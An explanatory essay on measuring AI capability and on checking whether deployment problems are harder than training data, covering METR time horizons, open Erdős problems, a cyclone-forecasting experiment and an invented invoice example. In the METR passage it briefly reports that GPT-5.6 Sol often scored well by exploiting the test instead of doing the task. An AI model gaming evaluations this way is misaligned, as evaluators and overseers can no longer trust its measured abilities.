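To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence about where its accuracy would drop. The 95% confidence interval for its estimated task length ran from 5 to 66 hours at the time.

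The problem was worse for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. Its estimated horizon was about 17 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often got high scores by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. According to Metavert, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

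Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set has more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which the human completion times are estimated. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If this second-hand figure is right, the breaking point is well above the old 16-hour limit.

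The models did much worse on work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results do not fit easily on a curve that measures difficulty by how long a task takes people, because a short task can require more judgment than a long routine coding task.

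*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examined the human task times. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded, which underestimates a task's length if many people give up on it. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. That rate could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the published data do not show.

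None of these corrections accounts for the unknown training data. METR keeps its tasks private, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but developers may have trained the model on other tasks that are just as long. If a horizon grows from 4 to 12 hours, the newer model may be better at extrapolating from short tasks, or its developers may have trained it on longer ones.

### Open mathematical problems

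A stricter way to rule out memorised answers is to use problems that nobody has solved, though testers still have to check that a problem is unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). GPT-5 had instead found solutions already in the literature.

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a more careful test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their difficulty and mathematical interest. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It got one attempt per problem, with at most $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time.

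A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more. These are all its solutions:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
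| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The fixed-budget run included only the first two. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts on other problems produced no solution.

By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. The count includes solutions from any source, regardless of cost, so 17 out of 68 is not the success rate of any model.

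A model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, so a failure on this test does not necessarily mean that the mathematics was too hard. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier solution by an OpenAI model, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep result that the Lean library did not yet contain.

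There is good evidence that Astra did not succeed by copying complete solutions. Nobody had published one before August 2026, and no model that Epoch AI had tested by the end of October had a training cutoff later than June 2026. The four proofs of problem 126 also seem to contain three distinct arguments, which would be surprising if Astra had memorized a single answer.

It is much less clear whether they also show algorithmic extrapolation. Problem 1 is to find how small the largest number in a set of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. The sets {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} both have this property, but the largest number is smaller in the second. Erdős suspected that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra found a way to construct sets whose largest number is as small a fraction of 2^n as one likes.

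This problem is short to state, and its size does not explain why it stayed open for more than 90 years. Mathematicians may have missed an idea that leads to a fairly simple construction. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change in existing methods can solve even famous open problems, and that solutions often combine known ideas in a new way. Such a solution can be an important discovery even if it takes no more steps than proofs the model has already learned from.

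The mathematical literature also contains very long and difficult proofs, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem, and models have probably trained on many of them. A problem can therefore be new to the model and unsolved by people but no harder than its training examples by any stated measure. To demonstrate algorithmic extrapolation, researchers would have to show that the solution required more computation than any solution in the training data. They could count the steps in Astra's Lean proofs, but they would also need the longest comparable proof in its training data, which only OpenAI could look for.

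## How to find out whether deployment will be harder than training

A developer, unlike an outside tester, can measure whether deployment is harder than training, because it has the training data and can log what users submit.

### Why training data tend to be easier

Supervised training needs answers, and people can only supply them for problems they have solved. Suppose a company collects 1,000 requests, of which 600 are easy, 300 medium and 100 hard. Its experts can answer 95% of the easy requests, 70% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, so the training set has 570 easy, 210 medium and 20 hard examples. Hard problems make up 10% of the requests but only 2.5% of the training set, and a test set drawn from the same labelled examples will also have too few of them.

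If a program generates the problems, its designer must choose a largest size, such as the 32 bits in the parity experiments. With recorded data, the length of the record sets a similar limit. An event with a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year has an 83% chance of not appearing in 37 years of records.

People also give systems harder work as the systems improve. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) give the example of addition in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Early language models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them to add. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which may lead people to use them as calculators.

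None of this makes a shift towards harder problems certain. Some developers deliberately select hard problems for training, and many everyday requests are simple.

### A weather model trained without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the strongest events are missing from the training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead and makes longer forecasts by taking its own output as the next input.

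The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. Sun and colleagues removed every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which roughly meant removing all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. They then tested the network on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa:

| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
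|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| The 25% with strong tropical cyclones | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| A random 25%, none with strong tropical cyclones | About as good as with all the data |
| Those with strong cyclones in the Western Pacific | Some skill on Western Pacific storms |
| Those with strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Some skill on North Atlantic storms |

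As a control, the random removal made the training set just as small but kept the strong storms, so the training set's size cannot explain the failure. Sun and colleagues also trained each version five times from different starting parameters, so that the result would not depend on one unusual run.

The problem did not show up in the usual scores. All versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the version trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the full version at predicting storm paths. But when it started from a storm stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

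A Category 5 cyclone is represented on the same grid as a weaker one, and a five-day forecast takes the same number of steps for both. The experiment is therefore evidence about difficulty shift in general, but provides little evidence about longer computations. It also covers only one network and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect similar networks to have the same weakness, but they did not test any.

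Newer models can forecast cyclones well. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use outperformed IFS-ENS, a leading conventional forecasting system, by a larger relative margin near cyclones than globally. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the evaluation used existing models, not ones retrained without strong storms.

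### How long coding agents run unattended

There is little data on how difficulty changes after release. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes and runs software. Anthropic measured how long the model worked each time before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed fairly stable, so a developer who tracked only the average or the median would have missed the change.

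Longer turns do not prove that the tasks became harder. A faster model finishes the same task sooner, and a user who trusts the tool may let it run longer. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. Anthropic did not compare these tasks with the training data, so we cannot tell from these figures whether deployment was harder than training.

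Harder work may also get less supervision. Anthropic analysed individual actions, such as running a program or editing a file, by agents that its customers had built. It found some human involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A language model classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are probably too high.

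### A procedure in five steps

1. Choose several measures of difficulty that need no labels.
2. Compare their distributions in the training set, the test set and logged deployment inputs, looking above all at the upper tail.
3. Hold out the hardest band of labelled examples, train on the rest, and plot accuracy by difficulty.
4. Repeat the test with more test-time computation.
5. Weight the accuracy in each band by the band's share in deployment, and give no estimate for bands without data.

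Step 1 rules out many familiar measures of difficulty, such as the failure rate of a pool of models or the minimum viewing time of an image, because they require correct answers, which nobody has for most deployment inputs. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used several measures that a program can compute from the question alone, such as the number of carries in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They chose these measures by asking people how hard they expected the questions to be, and found that accuracy generally fell as the measures rose. For tasks that rearrange or edit a text, however, their measure included the length of the correct output, which a developer would not know for new inputs.

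Using a single measure of difficulty is risky because different measures often disagree, as Kordi and colleagues found. They also warn against relying on models' confidence, since it often doesn't match their abilities. A reasonable set of measures might include input size, an estimated number of steps, and how often the model's answers differ across several attempts.

### The comparison and the holdout on an invented dataset

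Suppose a company trains a model to work out the total of an invoice, including discounts and taxes. Accountants have checked 20,000 invoices for training, and the company has logged 5,000 invoices from customers in a trial. The number of lines is one measure of difficulty that needs no labels. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Lines | Training and test | Deployment log |
|---|---|---|
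| 1–5 | 60% | 40% |
| 6–10 | 30% | 30% |
| 11–20 | 9% | 18% |
| 21–40 | 1% | 9% |
| Over 40 | 0% | 3% |

The typical invoice has become a little longer, but long invoices have become much more common. Invoices with more than 20 lines make up 1% of the training set and 12% of the log.

A small log could miss the top band. If 3% of invoices have more than 40 lines, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing none. Even if none of the 5,000 logged invoices had more than 40 lines, the true share could still be about 0.06%. Logs can also make deployment look too easy, because customers may not submit invoices they expect the model to get wrong.

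For step 3, the hardest band with labels is the one with 21 to 40 lines, which has 200 invoices in the training set. The company sets 100 of them aside for testing. It then trains one version of the model on everything that remains, one without the other 100 long invoices, and one without 100 randomly chosen shorter invoices, as a control like that of Sun and colleagues:

| Lines | Nothing further removed | 100 long invoices removed | 100 shorter invoices removed |
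|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 6–10 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 11–20 | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| 21–40 | 85% | 55% | 85% |
| **Weighted by the training mix** | **98.2%** | **97.8%** | **98.2%** |

The versions differ by less than half a point on the ordinary test, but removing the long examples lowers the score on long invoices by 30 points. With 100 test invoices, the 55% score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

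Errors that build up line by line do not explain the drop either. If every line carried the same independent risk of error, doubling an invoice from 15 lines to 30 would lower accuracy from 94% to about 88%. The version without long examples did much worse than this, so it had probably not learned a method that works at any length.

The company has no labels for invoices with more than 40 lines, so the holdout tests a similar jump in length on labeled invoices. A model that handles 21 to 40 lines after training on at most 20 has a better chance of handling 41 to 80 after training on at most 40. If the model fails on the holdout, the company should not assume it will work on longer invoices. Even a model that passes may fail on them, since some maze networks solved most 33×33 mazes but no 59×59 mazes. The company should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because models with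 equal scores on short problems can differ widely on long ones.

Such a holdout can require a lot of computing. Sun and colleagues trained 25 networks, each for about a week on four graphics processors, or about 700 processor-days in all. They could not save time by adapting the published FourCastNet, because it had already trained on the strong storms. The same objection applies to a language model whose pretraining text may contain the hard problems. If a program can generate harder problems and their answers, a developer can test on those directly.

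### More computation and the deployment mix

Step 4 helps explain a failure on the holdout. If the 55% rises to 80% when the model may write twice as many tokens, the model probably had a usable method but too few tokens to apply it. If the score doesn't improve, the company probably needs longer training examples or a different design. Extra iterations helped models solve harder parity problems and mazes but hardly helped with Sudoku, so a developer cannot assume either result.

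More computation can also turn correct answers into wrong ones, a problem called overthinking in recurrent networks. The company should therefore fix a stopping rule using the easier bands before applying it to the hardest band. Choosing the number of iterations that works best on the held-out invoices would overstate how well the model does on problems without known answers.

Step 5 uses the sum over difficulty bands. With the accuracies of the first version of the model, the four bands with data contribute

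0.40 × 99% + 0.30 × 98% + 0.18 × 95% + 0.09 × 85% = 93.75%

These bands cover 97% of the invoices, so the model should get about 96.6% of those right, compared with 98.2% on the ordinary test. The company has no estimate for the remaining 3%, which have more than 40 lines. Accuracy on all invoices could be anywhere from 93.75%, if the model gets all of those wrong, to 96.75%, if it gets them all right.

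The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on test and deployment invoices in the same band. This would be wrong if, in the top labelled band, most deployment invoices had nearly 40 lines and most test invoices had just over 20. Narrower bands reduce the problem but leave fewer test examples in each.

### Errors that persist on easy tasks

The accuracy curve may not reveal a level of difficulty below which a model is safe. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked for such a level in 32 language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. They tested the models on sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks, with 15 wordings of each instruction.

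Accuracy fell as the questions became harder for people, but the models also failed on some very easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions of any task, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. On science questions, however, it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

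A developer therefore has to measure the error rate on the easy bands as well, especially since they may contain most of the inputs. If 70% of inputs are easy and the model gets 2% of them wrong, that is 1.4% of all inputs. A hard band with 5% of inputs and a 20% error rate adds only 1%.

The models date from 2023 or earlier, and none used long reasoning or outside tools, so their error rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The study is still a good reason to check the easy bands instead of assuming that a model that solves hard problems also solves easy ones.

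### Warning signs at run time

A developer can also look for signs of trouble in a system already in use, such as falling confidence, measured by a low probability for the answer or by disagreement between several models. The cyclone study is strong evidence against relying on agreement. Sun and colleagues used five separately trained networks, none of which had strong cyclones in its training data, to forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting conditions. Because the networks shared the same gap in their training data, they agreed in every forecast that the storm would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for five days.

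A language model can express low confidence by declining to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that models rarely became more likely to decline as questions got harder, and that newer models tended to give plausible wrong answers where older ones had given no answer. More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But it most commonly stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which is not a sign that the model expects to fail. Anthropic also warns that the model may not stop at the right moments.

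A developer can check whether a recurrent network's internal values settle, a property closely related to path independence. But the maze networks that Knutson and colleagues studied could settle on a wrong answer or reach a correct one without settling. A change in how often a network settles may be worth investigating, but whether it settles on a single problem is weak evidence about whether that answer is correct.

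It is easy to detect when a system reaches an iteration or token limit, which means it stopped before it had finished. The developer can run the same input again with a higher limit. However, systems often fail without reaching a limit. In the experiments with the Tower of Hanoi and similar puzzles, reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed.

The most direct warning is an answer that fails a check. A program can confirm that a proposed anagram uses exactly the given letters, or that a path through a maze doesn't cross a wall. Some checks cover only part of what makes an answer correct. For example, a path that crosses no walls may still be a long detour.

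A check can also be useless if good answers fail it too. In a real cyclone, the pressure force towards the centre approximately balances the forces that act outwards:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f · V

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the cyclone's centre, V is the wind speed around the centre, g is the acceleration due to gravity and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. Sun and colleagues found that the forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones, so the check would have rejected the fairly good forecasts along with the bad ones.

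People are also unreliable checkers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked participants to judge whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong ones, and were no more likely to reject answers as the questions got harder. They reliably caught errors only in easy sums and in a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. Most participants were not experts, so specialists might do better in their own fields.

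The developer can use the holdout from step 3 to test any of these signs before release. The developer knows which answers in the held-out band are wrong, so they can count how many of those trigger the warning. Suppose a warning catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones. At 55% accuracy, it would give 360 correct warnings and 55 false ones per 1,000 answers. At 98% accuracy, it would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, and users might soon learn to ignore it.

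### Rating tasks by the demands they make

Line counts work for invoices, but requests to a general language model have no common measure of size. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) instead rate each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. Asking for ten simple sums instead of one raises a question's rating for amount of work, but not for quantitative reasoning.

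Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a written description and examples for every level. GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample. Rating a question this way requires only the question, whereas item response theory also needs models' answers to estimate difficulty. A developer could therefore use these ratings in step 2 to compare training data with deployment logs on 18 scales at once.

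The researchers also estimated the abilities of 15 language models on the same scales. An ability of 4 means the model should solve about half the questions that demand level 4 on that scale and no more than 4 on any other. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. Typical problems in GSM8K, the school word problems, demand levels of 0 to 2, and the model solved 90.5% of them. It solved 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems that demand about 4 or 5 on some of these scales.

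To predict success on single questions, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the 18 ratings and a score for how hard it is to guess the answer. The second column of the table gives the probability that the forest ranks a question the model solved above one it failed, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. The third gives the average gap between predicted and actual success rates:

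| Questions to predict | Ranked correctly | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, slightly worse on new tasks, and much worse on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over to unfamiliar questions.

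A new benchmark is not necessarily harder, though. The researchers left out whole tasks and benchmarks rather than the questions rated most demanding, so their results do not show how well the method predicts success on questions more demanding than any it has data for. In the 2025 preprint, they attribute the weaker predictions partly to a shortage of extremely difficult questions, which left too few failures by the strongest models to learn from.

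### Difficulty that nobody measured

The procedure can miss a shift along a measure that the developer did not choose. For example, after Sun and colleagues removed the strong tropical cyclones from the training data, it still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These storms get their energy in a different way from tropical cyclones and have a different relationship between wind and pressure, and the network did not transfer what it had learned from them to the test storms. A comparison of global pressure readings would have been misleading, because it would have shown plenty of training storms with pressures as low as those of the test storms.

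Deployment problems can also look less familiar than they are. Strong Western Pacific cyclones were in a new location for the network trained without any from that region. The network still had some success with them because their physics is similar to that of the North Atlantic storms in its training data.

In the invoice example, customers might start sending invoices in which a discount on one line depends on the total of several others. These could be much harder without being any longer, so step 2 would show no change in the number of lines. To detect this, the company could have accountants check a random sample of deployment invoices in each length band. If the model gets 80% of the sampled invoices with 11 to 20 lines right instead of the expected 95%, something other than length has probably changed. This check works only where people can still find the correct answers.

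### Curves that run past the data

When a band has no data, extending a curve fitted to the other bands gives only an untested estimate. The ability estimates of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues partly rely on this method. Their battery has very few good questions at the highest level, yet some models have estimated abilities above 5. To fit the curves, the researchers added an artificial point where success falls to zero at level 20, and gave it half of the total weight. Presumably every model fails at some level of difficulty, but nobody has measured where. The random forest has a different weakness, because its trees sort questions by thresholds. Once a rating is above the highest threshold, raising it further does not change the prediction.

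The invented invoice data show how much the choice of curve can matter. One common choice is

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·n))

where n is the number of lines and a and b are fitted numbers. Another uses the logarithm of n instead of n. If both curves pass through the measured accuracies at 15 and 30 lines, they give:

| Lines | Measured | Curve in n | Curve in log n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 98% | 99.7% |
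| 8 | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 15 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 30 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 60 | No data | 34% | 63% |

Both curves are within about one point of every measurement, but they differ by 29 points at 60 lines. A model that ignores everything after line 40 could produce the same measurements and would get almost every 60-line invoice wrong.
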